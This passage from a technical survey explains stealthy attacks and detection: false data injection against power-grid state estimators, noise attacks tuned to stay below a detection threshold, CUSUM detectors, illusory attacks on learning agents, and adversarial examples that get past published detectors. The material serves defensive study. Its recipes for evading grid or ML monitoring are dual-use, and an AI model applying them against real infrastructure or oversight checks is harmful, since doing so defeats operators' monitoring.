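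Xu and colleagues note that the guarantee also requires scoring rules fixed independently of the records under inspection, for example by training the model on a separate part of the data. Their own implementation trains and scores the model on the same records, so the guarantee does not cover it.

In tests against attackers who knew about the defence, the success rate after treatment was at most 2.4%. One of these attacks mixed features from different classes to confuse CLIP, which lowered its success rate to between 78% and 85% even without a defence. Adapting the clean-label attacks barely lowered their success rate without a defence, but the poisoned records that escaped the filter carried only weak traces of the trigger.

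Those adaptive tests, like the main tests, used a poisoning rate of 5%, except for clean-label attacks, where it was 50%, so they don't show how well the method works when poisoning is rare. If only 150 of 50,000 images were poisoned, the defender would still flag at least 10% of the data, and at least 97% of the flagged images would be clean. Unlearning their correct labels could reduce the model's accuracy, although accuracy did not fall at the 5% rate, where at least half of the flagged images were clean.

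## Sparse and gradual attacks on sensor readings

Defenders can check sensor readings against physical laws, which they usually can't do with training data. The power flowing into a town must equal the power the town uses plus losses, so a single falsified reading will usually conflict with the others. But an attacker who controls several sensors can falsify their readings so that they agree, and a patient one can make each change too small to notice.

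### False readings that fit the grid

The operator of a power grid needs to know the voltage and phase at every bus, a point where lines, generators or customers connect. Meters measure related quantities, such as the power flowing along each line, and there are usually more readings than unknowns. A state estimator finds the values that fit the readings best, using the model

y = Hx + noise

Here y is the list of readings, x is the unknown state, and H is a matrix that depends on the layout of the grid. The operator then compares the readings with what the estimate predicts. If the difference, called the residual, is large, the operator assumes that some readings are bad.

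Suppose a town draws power from two lines, with one meter on each line and a third on the total. The unknowns are the two line flows. The table, which leaves out noise, shows what happens when an attacker tries to make the first line appear to carry 36 megawatts instead of 30.

| | Line 1 | Line 2 | Total | Estimated flow on line 1 | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 30 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
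| One meter altered | 36 | 20 | 50 | 34 | 3.5 |
| Two meters altered | 36 | 20 | 56 | 36 | 0 |

Altering two meters moves the estimate further than altering one, and leaves no trace in the residual. Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter described the general case in 2009, in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*. An attacker who wants to shift the estimated state by c adds Hc to the readings. The estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

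(y + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = y − Hx̂

This is the same residual as before the attack, noise included, so a lower threshold would not help. Within the model, the size of c doesn't matter either. But H is a linear approximation around the grid's current operating point, so a very large false change would fit the real equations less well.

### How many sensors the attacker must touch

In the town example, no attack on a single meter can leave the residual unchanged, but an attack on any two meters can. For example, the attacker could raise the reading on line 1 by 6 and lower the reading on line 2 by 6 without changing the total. In general, the number of sensors in the smallest undetectable attack is the smallest number of nonzero entries that Hc can have when c is nonzero. This number is hard to calculate for a large grid.

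If the operator installs a second meter at each of the three points, the attacker has to alter four meters instead of two. The operator could also rule out undetectable attacks by protecting any two of the three original meters from tampering, because two correct readings determine both flows. Kim and Poor found in 2011 that protecting a small fraction of a grid's sensors can make such attacks much harder to construct.

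Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, express redundancy through sparse observability. A system is θ-sparse observable if the defender can still work out the state after losing any θ sensors. Two different states of such a system always produce different readings on at least θ + 1 sensors, so the defender can detect any attack on up to θ sensors when there is no noise.

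Recovering the true state despite an attack on any k sensors takes twice as much redundancy, so the system must be 2k-sparse observable. Suppose instead that two states, A and B, differ in the readings of only 2k sensors. If the true state is A, the attacker can make k of those sensors report what they would under B. The defender would see the same readings if the true state were B and the attacker had falsified the other k sensors, so no method can tell which state is real.

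| Sensors | θ | Corrupted sensors the defender can always detect | Corrupted sensors the defender can always correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two line flows and their total | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Three meters on the same line | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Two meters on each line and two on the total | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Five meters on the same line | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The first row shows why the operator in the town example can't repair the attack on one meter. Readings of 36, 20 and 50 show that something is wrong, but any one of the three could be false. With three meters on the same line, the operator can take a majority vote, which works if only one is false. If the attacker makes two of them agree on a false value, the operator still sees that the meters disagree but will trust the wrong pair.

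In a system that changes over time, one sensor can reveal more than one unknown. For instance, two successive readings of a car's position also give its speed. Mishra and colleagues therefore treat each sensor's readings over a period as a single unit, and the same counting rules apply.

Noise makes corrupted sensors harder to identify because the readings of uncorrupted sensors also differ slightly. Mishra and colleagues have the defender run a separate Kalman filter, a standard method of tracking a changing state from noisy readings, on each set of sensors that could be uncorrupted. The defender then looks for a set whose readings agree with that set's estimate over a long period. The chosen set may include a corrupted sensor, but only if the corruption adds almost nothing to the estimation error.

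In one simulation, an attacker falsified two of five sensors at random. The defender tested all ten groups of three, and only the untouched group passed. If five of 15 sensors may be corrupted, there are 3,003 groups to test, and a search that used information from each failed group was about ten times faster than trying every group. The method depends on the attacker using the same sensors throughout, since otherwise no fixed group would stay clean for long enough.

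### Noise that hides information

An attacker may not want the operator to believe any particular false state. It can be enough to make the readings less informative. Ye, Esnaola and colleagues (2020), in *Information Theoretic Data Injection Attacks with Sparsity Constraints*, study an attacker who adds random, normally distributed noise to some of the readings and chooses its variance to minimize

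I(state; readings) + λ × D(altered readings, normal readings)

I is the mutual information, which measures how much the readings reduce the operator's uncertainty about the state. The attacker wants I to be small so that the readings are less useful whatever estimation method the operator uses. D is the KL divergence of the altered readings from normal ones, and keeping it small makes the attack hard to detect. The weight λ is at least 1, and a more cautious attacker uses a higher value.

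The formula for one sensor shows how the two goals interact. Suppose the true signal has a variance of 99 and the sensor's own noise has a variance of 1. The mutual information is then ½ ln(1 + 99/1), or 2.30 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). If the attacker adds noise with variance v, this falls to ½ ln(1 + 99/(1 + v)), and the divergence rises from zero to

½ (v/100 − ln(1 + v/100))

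The best v solves a quadratic equation, v² + v = 9,900/λ.

| Weight λ | Variance of the added noise | Information left (nats) | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 2.30 | 0 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 1.17 | 0.002 |
| 16 | 24.4 | 0.79 | 0.013 |
| 4 | 49.3 | 0.54 | 0.046 |
| 1 | 99 | 0.34 | 0.151 |

Even the most cautious attacker in the table destroys about half the information. The added noise is nine times as strong as the sensor's own noise, but the detector compares it with the reading's whole normal variation, which is ten times larger than the added noise.

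The added variance falls roughly with the square root of λ. Two papers by Ye and colleagues give conflicting formulas for an attack on every sensor at once. The variance falls in proportion to λ in the 2020 paper, but in proportion to the square root of λ in a 2022 follow-up. The one-sensor case supports the square root when the sensor has little noise.

An attacker can hide much less noise in a reading that other sensors help predict. If the operator can predict the reading from the rest of the grid with an error variance of 4, including the sensor's own noise, an attacker with λ = 16 can add noise with a variance of only 0.5, instead of 24.4. Ye and colleagues prove that an attacker limited to one sensor should choose the one whose reading the others predict least accurately, which is the sensor with the smallest diagonal entry in the inverse covariance matrix of the readings.

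With several sensors, the attacker also has to choose which ones to alter, and there are too many combinations to search. The 2020 paper uses a greedy method, in which the attacker picks the best single sensor, then the best of those that remain, and so on. This is fast, but it does not guarantee the best combination.

Ye and colleagues tested the method on a simulated 30-bus grid, one of the standard IEEE test cases. As the attacker altered more sensors, the information reaching the operator fell roughly linearly. The chance of detection also rose, but it jumped once the attacker passed a certain number of sensors. That number was the same for λ = 2 and λ = 30, so a more cautious attacker could not delay the jump. The researchers think the grid's layout determines that number.

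The follow-up, *Stealth Data Injection Attacks with Sparsity Constraints* (Ye, Esnaola and colleagues, 2022), compares attackers who add independent noise to each sensor with attackers who coordinate the noise. On grids with 9 and 14 buses, coordinated attacks left the operator with less information and were less likely to be detected than independent attacks on the same number of sensors. For coordinating attackers, the benefit of each additional sensor shrank exponentially, so most of the gain came from the first few. An attacker with very few sensors could still stay hidden, but only by doing less damage.

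In these simulations, the attacker knows the grid and the statistics of its readings exactly. The detector checks only one snapshot of readings at a time, which favours the attacker. A divergence of 0.002 nats is negligible in one snapshot, but it would add up to about 2 nats over a thousand independent snapshots.

### Attackers who act separately

Coordinated noise requires the altered sensors to share random numbers. Ye, Esnaola and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Stealth Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, ask what happens when a separate attacker controls each sensor and chooses only the variance of its own noise. They model this as three games:

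- Every attacker minimizes the same objective as a single attacker would, using the information and divergence of the whole grid.
- Each attacker counts only the information lost from its own sensor but still considers the divergence of the whole grid.
- Each attacker counts the information lost across the whole grid but considers only the divergence at its own sensor.

Each game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no attacker can improve on alone. The attackers reach it by taking turns choosing their best response to the others' choices. When they share one objective, the equilibrium is also the best attack that a single attacker could make with independent noise, so by acting separately they lose only the advantage of correlating their noise.

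On a simulated nine-bus grid, the attackers added too much noise at first. The first to move could easily hide a little extra noise because the grid was still clean, but by the end of the round the combined attack was too conspicuous for the chosen weight. They reduced the noise in the next round, and the information reaching the operator rose again before the attack settled.

Attackers who watch only their own sensor can badly misjudge their risk of detection. Suppose a reading normally has a variance of 100, and the operator can predict it from the other sensors with an error variance of 4. Adding noise with a variance of 24 raises that reading's own divergence by 0.012 nats, but raises the joint divergence of all the readings by 2 nats. In one snapshot, an operator would probably miss the attack by checking each sensor separately, but would have a good chance of noticing it by checking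 them jointly.

Ye and colleagues say that their attacks need no communication between locations. This is true of the noise itself, but the attackers also need to know the whole grid's statistics, and the turn-taking procedure requires each attacker to see what the others chose. If they can't, they would have to work out the equilibrium beforehand and all agree on the weight λ.

### Two meanings of "stealthy"

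Most attacks on physical systems last for many readings, so a definition of stealth must account for time. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) defines stealth by limiting the KL divergence per time step. This definition is based on the Chernoff-Stein lemma, which relates the divergence per step to how fast a detector's error rate can fall.

Under this definition, an attack can count as stealthy even if the defender is certain to discover it eventually. At 0.001 nats per step, the total reaches 10 nats after 10,000 steps. The table shows the best possible detection rate when the attack shifts every reading by the same small amount, the noise is independent, and the defender accepts a 5% false positive rate.

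| Steps | Total divergence (nats) | Best detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.8% |

Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, use a stricter definition, which has to hold for all time. An attack is stealthy only if no detector can do much better than guessing, however long it collects data. Let ε be the largest gap the attacker will tolerate between the detection rate and the false positive rate. By the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, the gap can't exceed ε if the total divergence stays at or below

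ln(1/(1 − ε²))

For ε = 0.1, this limit is about 0.01 nats for the entire attack. An attack that added 0.001 nats per step would reach it in ten steps. Within this limit, an attack that shifts the readings can raise the best detection rate from 5% to only about 7%, however long it lasts.

The limit is slightly stricter than necessary, because for a gap this small Pinsker's inequality gives the same guarantee with about 0.02 nats. Under either limit the total is fixed, so an attack that goes on indefinitely must produce less and less new evidence.

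The more useful definition depends on how long the attacker needs. Someone who wants to steal a little fuel every day for years cares whether the operator could prove it from a year of data, but a saboteur who can wreck a machine in an hour doesn't.

### What a given amount of evidence buys

Bai and colleagues work out how much damage an attacker can do for a given divergence per step. In their model, the attacker replaces the commands sent to a machine rather than its sensor readings, and the operator tracks the machine with a Kalman filter, which predicts each reading before it arrives. During normal operation, the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed, so a change in their distribution or a correlation between successive errors is evidence of an attack.

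The best attack avoids correlation altogether. The attacker adds random noise to the commands, shaped so that the prediction errors stay independent and normal but have δ times their usual variance. If the machine has only one sensor, this costs

r = ½ (δ − 1 − ln δ)

nats per step. The damage is the increase in the variance of the operator's estimation error, measured in units of the normal variance of the prediction errors, and it equals δ − 1.

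| Divergence per step, r (nats) | Greatest damage, δ − 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.065 |
| 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 3.5 |

When r, the evidence an attack leaves per step, is small, the damage is close to 2√r, so doubling the damage takes four times as much evidence. When r is large, the damage grows roughly in proportion to r. At r = 0.001 nats per step, the variance of the prediction errors rises by 6.5%. The operator could not notice this rise in 100 readings, but over 10,000 readings it is more than four times the chance variation.

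If the attacker instead has to stay within a total of 0.01 nats over those 10,000 steps, that leaves only a millionth of a nat per step. The greatest damage is then 0.002, an increase of 0.2 percent.

With N sensors, the attacker divides the divergence r equally among them, and the limit becomes N(δ − 1), with δ calculated from r/N. At 0.001 nats per step, going from one sensor to four roughly doubles the possible damage, from 0.065 to 0.13. The attacker can always reach this limit if the commands give full control over what every sensor shows, which requires at least as many commands as sensors. A machine with more sensors than commands may therefore be less vulnerable than the formula implies.

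Bai and colleagues also found that an attacker who knows the genuine commands and the system's parameters gains nothing from knowing the machine's exact state. However, they assume that every command eventually affects some reading. If certain commands could move the machine without changing any reading, an attacker could do damage and leave no evidence.

### Damage that needs no further evidence

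Bai and colleagues' model assumes that the sensor readings are not falsified, so they still show what the machine is doing. An attacker who falsifies the readings can sometimes do unlimited damage while leaving only a fixed amount of evidence. Khazraei and colleagues show that this depends on whether the machine is unstable, meaning that it would drift ever further from its target if nobody controlled it. Drones and cars that have to stay in a lane are unstable in this sense.

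Suppose the machine's distance from its target grows by 10% at every step unless the controller corrects it:

x(t + 1) = 1.1 x(t) + command + noise

The attacker subtracts a false offset s from every reading of the machine's true position x and lets s grow by 10% at every step, as x would without control. The difference x − s then follows the same equation as x would without an attack. The controller receives x − s and keeps it near zero, so x follows s away from the target.

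The initial offset is the only evidence of the attack, because every later reading looks just as it would if the machine had started in a slightly different place. If the operator normally knows the machine's position with a standard deviation of 1, an initial offset of 0.14 produces a divergence of 0.14²/2, or just under 0.01 nats, which is within the limit for ε = 0.1. After 50 steps the machine is about 16 units from its target, and after 100 steps about 1,900.

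The same attack fails on a stable machine. If distances shrink by 10% per step without control, the offset must shrink too to look natural, and within 50 steps it is almost gone. The attacker would have to keep adding to the offset to maintain it, and each addition would leave new evidence.

Khazraei and colleagues extend the analysis to machines with nonlinear dynamics that steer by camera. The attacker has to produce a sequence of false images that show the machine in the wrong place. The attack is harder to detect if the attacker has an accurate estimate of the machine's true state. Without an accurate estimate, stealth depends on how well the controller normally performs and how far the attacker wants to push the machine. Such attacks are easier to hide when the controller returns the machine to its target faster, because the false images settle into a normal-looking pattern sooner.

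The attacker also has to falsify every sensor whose readings would contradict the false data. If falsified camera data places a drifting car in the middle of its lane, a motion sensor may still record the drift. Redundant sensors therefore protect against gradual attacks as well as sparse ones, as long as at least one uncompromised sensor responds to the change.

### Detectors that add up small deviations

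Many gradual attacks do leave a small deviation in every reading, and a detector that judges readings one at a time throws most of that evidence away. A cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, keeps a running total. If z is the latest prediction error in standard deviations, the detector updates its total S by the rule

S = the larger of 0 and S + z − b

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting b at each step keeps the total near zero during normal operation. This version looks for upward deviations, and a second copy can look for downward ones.

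With b = 0.5 and h = 5, CUSUM raises a false alarm about once every 940 steps. A detector that flags single errors above 3.07 has the same false alarm rate. If an attack shifts every reading by one standard deviation, CUSUM raises an alarm after about 10 steps on average, compared with 52 for the single-reading detector. For a shift of half a standard deviation, the averages are 38 and about 200 steps. The single-reading detector is slightly quicker only for large shifts, of around three standard deviations.

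These averages assume a constant shift, but an attacker who knows the detector can choose each reading to avoid an alarm. The detection rate is then zero for any detector, so it can't show which one is better. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina et al., 2016) proposes a different measure. For each detector setting, it compares the average time between false alarms with the largest deviation an attacker can cause per unit of time without being detected.

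In the example, suppose the attacker controls the prediction error exactly and the false errors add up, as they would if each one pushed the operator's estimate a little further. Against the single-reading detector, the attacker can send an error of 3.07 at every step. Against CUSUM, the attacker can add error up to the threshold h once, and after that only b per step. The table compares settings that all give about 940 steps between false alarms.

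| Detector | Largest undetected total after 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Single readings, threshold 3.07 | 31 | 307 |
| CUSUM, b = 1, h = 2.6 | 13 | 103 |
| CUSUM, b = 0.5, h = 5 | 10 | 55 |
| CUSUM, b = 0.25, h = 8.5 | 11 | 34 |

A smaller b limits long attacks better, but it requires a higher threshold to keep false alarms rare, which lets the attacker introduce a larger deviation at the start. The operator therefore has to consider how quickly a deviation becomes dangerous. The last two settings are about equally good if a tank overflows after 10 steps, but the smallest b is clearly best if it takes 100.

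Urbina and colleagues reviewed earlier detection schemes and concluded that many did not limit the effect of a stealthy attacker. In simulations and in experiments on industrial equipment, well-chosen detectors limited it in several cases. However, CUSUM can only add up deviations that exist, so it does not help against false readings that satisfy the grid equations, or against a growing offset on an unstable machine once the attack is under way. It also works best with a fixed model of normal behaviour, because an attacker can gradually poison a model that the operator keeps refitting to recent data.

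### Illusory attacks

An agent that makes a series of decisions, such as a robot trained by trial and error, depends on its observations as a controller depends on its sensors. Most research on attacking such agents limits how much the attacker can change each observation. Small changes can still be easy to detect over time, because the resulting sequence of observations may be physically impossible. For example, a ball that moves steadily to the left should not jump back and forth by a few pixels between frames.

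*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) instead limits how detectable an attack is over the whole sequence of observations and actions. An attack is ε-illusory if the KL divergence between the distributions of these sequences with and without the attack is at most ε. (Khazraei and colleagues used ε for a gap between two rates.) If the divergence is zero, the illusion is perfect, and no test based on those sequences can detect it.

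Perfect illusions can still do damage. Suppose a robot must leave a corridor through an open door, which is at the left end on 90% of runs, and can see the door only through a camera that the attacker controls. If the attacker always shows the door at the wrong end, the robot will see it on the right in 90% of runs instead of 10%, a divergence of 1.76 nats per run. The attacker could instead show every right-hand door on the left and one in nine left-hand doors on the right. The camera would then show a left-hand door in 90% of runs, as it does without an attack, but would be wrong in 20% of all runs.

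The defender can discover this only with another source of information, such as a touch sensor or a record of whether the robot got out. Such an attack can change individual observations enormously, since a door at one end of a corridor looks nothing like a door at the other. A limit on the size of each change would exclude the attack, even though the defender cannot detect it from the images.

Franzmeyer and colleagues trained attacks to do as much damage as possible within the limit, with a penalty on divergence that the training procedure adjusted automatically. These attacks were much harder for automated detectors to catch than earlier ones. People in a small study also found them harder to recognize, though the researchers consider that result only suggestive.

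The limit applies to each run separately. If an attack leaves 0.01 nats of evidence per run and the runs are independent, a defender who keeps the records of 1,000 runs has 10 nats of evidence. That is enough to expose almost any such attack if the defender knows precisely what normal runs look like. Only a perfect illusion, which leaves no evidence in any run, can be repeated indefinitely without being detected.

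## Small and sparse changes to inputs at test time

An attacker can also mislead a classifier after training by altering a single input, such as a photograph or a loan application. A single input cannot be checked against earlier readings, so researchers have mostly measured the stealth of these attacks by the size of the change. But the smallest change that fools a classifier is often easy to detect.

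### The smallest change that works

He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, give the standard form of the problem:

minimize ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, f the classifier and δ the attacker's change. The double bars stand for whichever norm the attacker wants to keep small.

The problem has an exact solution for a linear classifier. Suppose the classifier computes the score w·x + b and chooses one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. An attacker who starts from a positive score s has to lower it by slightly more than s to change the class.

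- L2: the attacker changes each feature in proportion to its weight. The change has length s/‖w‖₂.
- L-infinity: the attacker changes every feature by the same amount, s divided by the sum of the absolute weights, in whichever direction lowers the score.
- L0: the attacker changes a single feature. Any feature with a nonzero weight will do, but the one with the largest weight needs the smallest change.

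The next table gives the three solutions for weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1 and a score of 36.

| Norm minimized | Change to each feature | Features changed | Largest change | L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | −5, −3, −1, −1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| L-infinity | −3.6, −3.6, −3.6, −3.6 | 4 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| L0 | −7.2, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

If the features have a limited range, changing one of them may not be enough. Suppose a mid-grey image has 10,000 pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), every weight is 1 or −1, and the score is 100. The L-infinity solution changes every pixel by 0.01, which nobody would see. The L0 solution turns 200 pixels completely black or white.

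The boundaries between a neural network's classes are curved, so attackers usually approach them in small steps, following the gradient. This doesn't work directly for L0, the number of changed features, because shrinking a change doesn't lower the count until the change reaches zero. *σ-zero* (2024) therefore replaces the count with a smooth approximation. An older method, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), changes the most influential feature, recalculates, and repeats until the classifier errs or the attacker reaches a limit. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) cites an early result in which JSMA succeeded 97% of the time while changing 4% of the features.

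### Stopping at the boundary

The smallest change that flips the label leaves the input just past the decision boundary, where a little random noise can push it back. A defender can therefore make several noisy copies of each input and check whether they all get the same label.

In the four-feature example, suppose the defender makes ten copies of each input, adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to every feature, and flags the input if any copy gets a different label. The score then varies with a standard deviation of 12. A clean input with a score of 36 is three standard deviations from the boundary, so the noise rarely changes its label, and the false positive rate for such inputs is 1.3%.

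| L2 length of the attacker's change | Score afterwards | Noisy copies whose label changes | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (the minimum) | just below 0 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 8 | −12 | 16% | 82% |
| 10 | −24 | 2.3% | 21% |
| 12 | −36 | 0.13% | 1.3% |

By doubling the size of the change, the attacker makes the altered input as stable as a clean one. A detector that measured distance from clean data might now catch it, so the best size depends on which detector the defender uses. (RPP, the backdoor detector described earlier, looks for the opposite sign, unusual stability.)

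Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested a defence that blurs each image slightly before classifying it. Blurring undid 80% of attacks that stopped just past the classifier's decision boundary. An attack that didn't account for the blur had to make changes three times as large to survive it.

Instability also has causes other than closeness to the boundary. In *The Odds are Odd* (2019), altered images were further from the nearest boundary than natural ones, with an average L2 distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27. The paper proposed a detector that uses the direction in which noise moves the classifier's output, since noise tends to push an altered image back towards its true class.

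An attacker can remove that sign too. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) found that, with enough noise, the test caught more than 96% of ordinary attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. It caught less than 2.2% of attacks designed to make the output change under noise as it would for a clean image.

### Few large changes or many small ones

Suppose a clean pixel in the 10,000-pixel image typically differs from the average of its neighbours by 0.05. The L-infinity attack changes each pixel by 0.01, so a detector that compares neighbours will miss it. The L0 attack changes 200 pixels by 0.5 each, and the same detector will find them easily.

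A detector that measures only total distance could miss both. The L0 attack moves the image an L2 distance of about 7. If the original image is 20 from its class centre and the change points in an unrelated direction, the distance rises only to 21.2.

Changing every feature carries a different risk, because some features hardly vary in clean data. Carlini and Wagner found an example in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits whose border pixels are almost always zero. Typical attacks made these pixels slightly positive, and a detector based on principal component analysis (which, like the SVD detector, finds the directions in which data vary) caught the change. An attack on a few pixels inside the digit would not change the border. A denser attack could also avoid changing it if the attacker knew about the problem. On the photographs of CIFAR-10, where border pixels vary as much as the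 others, the detector found no difference between clean and attacked images.

Tabular data have many such features. An attack that slightly changes every field of a loan application might give the applicant 2.3 previous loans, which a simple check would reject. He et al. therefore measure how many features an attack changes and how far the record moves from typical data, as well as the length of the change. LowProFool, one of the attacks in their benchmark, uses a weighted norm that heavily penalizes changes to the fields a human reviewer is most likely to check.

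A patch, such as a printed sticker, changes a small group of neighbouring pixels by a large amount. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) lists several defences that detect or mask patches. Their best reported results range from about 46% to 93.5%, but on different data sets and attacks. The highest came from a method based on outlier detection.

### Ten broken detectors

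By 2017, researchers had proposed many detectors for altered images, usually assuming that such images differ from natural ones in some basic way. Carlini and Wagner tested ten of these detectors, from seven papers, against three kinds of attacker: one who didn't know about the detector, one who knew its design but not its parameters, and one who knew both.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even against the first attacker, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. One detector that had caught 99% of simpler attacks on CIFAR-10 caught 81% of the stronger ones, with a false positive rate of 28%.

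For the attacker who knew everything, they added the detector to the objective:

minimize ‖δ‖² + c × (loss for failing to fool the classifier + loss for being detected)

Here ‖δ‖ is the L2 norm, and c sets how much success matters relative to the size of the change. All ten detectors failed. The table shows how much larger the average change had to be for some of them.

| Detector | Data | L2 length without detector | L2 length that evades it |
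|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for altered images | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Density of internal features | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Random dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Network that reads inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Random dropout | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

The dropout detector switches off random parts of the classifier and checks whether its answers agree, so it too measures instability. It was the most successful of the ten, forcing attackers to make a change five times as large on CIFAR-10, though people still couldn't see it. On MNIST, the detector had caught 96% of simple attacks with a false positive rate below 1%. Those attacks included JSMA, so changing only a few features did not protect it from detection.

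The dropout detector still caught 60% of the altered images in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade it, because their objective was hard to optimize. When they looked for changes that fooled many randomly reduced versions of the classifier at once, they succeeded 98% of the time. This shows that a detector can appear robust because the attack used to test it was poor.

They recommended that designers test against strong attacks that target the detector, use more than one data set, publish their code, and report the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%. Some recent work follows this advice. *GraphRectify* (2026), for instance, tests its detector with attacks that try to fool the classifier and the detector at once. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) reports that a detector reduced an attack's success rate on particle-physics data to between 5% and 8%. However, the attacks came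 from separate training runs and did not try to evade that detector, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows about it.

### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that any detector robust to changes of size e can be used to build a classifier robust to changes of size e/2. Detecting an altered input is therefore closer in difficulty to classifying it correctly than it seems, even though the defender doesn't have to work out what the input originally was.

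In this result, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust at distance e around a clean input x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels everything within e of x. The new classifier handles an input z as follows:

1. Run the detector on z. If the detector accepts z, use its label.
2. If the detector rejects z, search for an accepted input within e/2 of z and use the label of that input instead.

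Suppose an attacker moves a clean input x by at most e/2 to produce z. The search will always find an input, because x itself is within e/2 of z and the detector accepts x. Any input the search finds is within e/2 of z, and therefore within e of x. The detector accepts this input, so its label is correct by the definition of robustness.

The argument comes from error-correcting codes and matches the earlier rule for sensors, where detecting k corrupted sensors takes half as much redundancy as correcting them. It works for any distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route), including the number of changed pixels. A detector robust to any change of ten pixels would therefore give a classifier robust to any change of five.

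A similar construction works in reverse. Given a classifier robust at e/2, the defender can build a detector robust at e by rejecting any input within e/2 of another that the classifier labels differently. But this detector also rejects clean inputs on which the classifier wasn't robust.

Neither construction is practical. For a neural network, the search in step 2 covers an enormous space, with no reliable way to find an accepted input. Tramèr uses the result to check whether published claims are plausible. One paper claimed that its CIFAR-10 detector had 75% robust accuracy against changes with an L2 length of 2.9, which implies a slow classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30%. Of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed, though none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. Most of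 the papers had tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector, and stronger attacks later broke many of the detectors.

The theorem does not prove these claims false. A slow classifier could in principle be much more robust than a fast one, which would make a good detector less surprising. Tramèr doubts that slow classifiers are much more robust, because robust classifiers seem to be limited by a lack of data rather than computing power, and the construction needs no extra data. The results for detectors with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely. The best guaranteed detector had 37% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity distance of 8/255, and the best guaranteed classifier had 39% at half that distance.

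The proof doesn't cover patches, because a patch's size is usually measured by the number of adjacent pixels it covers, and this measure doesn't obey the triangle inequality. The proof also applies to detectors that check one input at a time, so it doesn't rule out a strong test on a whole batch.

### Recent tests

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second network to check a classifier's answers and then attacked both together. They counted only altered images that had fooled the classifier. The L-infinity attack could change every pixel value by up to 8/255, and the L2 attack could make a change with an L2 norm of 3.

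| Data | Attack | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Detection rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 22% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| STL-10 | L-infinity | 29% | 47% |
| STL-10 | L2 | 47% | 62% |

Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained the detector only on L-infinity attacks, and on CIFAR-10 it did no better than chance against the L2 attack. On STL-10, another set of photographs, the L-infinity attack was the harder one to detect, which the choice of training attacks can't explain. The attacks' budgets may explain both results, because on each data set the attack with the larger L2 budget was harder to detect. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so changing each by up to 8/255 gives an L2 length of at most 1.7, well below the L2 attack's limit of 3. A full-size STL-10 image has nine times as many numbers, which raises the maximum to 5.2.

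Tramèr's check suggests that the L-infinity result is believable. At the detector's usual setting, about 57% of the altered CIFAR-10 images got past the detector, 5.5% of clean images raised false alarms, and the classifier mislabelled 7% of clean images. These rates imply a robust accuracy of about 30%, far below the 79% that the best robust classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached at half the distance.

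Evidence on sparse attacks is patchier. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that changed 10, 20, 50 or 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each CIFAR-10 image. Their method compares a batch of incoming images with a set of clean ones, using the spread of the classifier's internal features and how much those features vary under noise. At a 5% false positive rate, it detected nearly every attacked batch, even when only ten pixels per image were changed. Zhou and colleagues don't report the attacks' success rate, so it is unclear how much damage detection would prevent.

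*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) measures how well attacks succeed but uses no detector. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, attacks on at most ten pixels cut one classifier's accuracy from 70.9% to 50.2%, fooling it on about 29% of the images it had classified correctly. This classifier had been trained to resist sparse attacks, and an ordinary one would probably do worse. The two studies suggest that changing 1% of the pixels can substantially reduce accuracy but is easy to detect in a batch. However, they used different data and classifiers, and the sparse attacks on Zhou and colleagues' detector were not designed to evade it.

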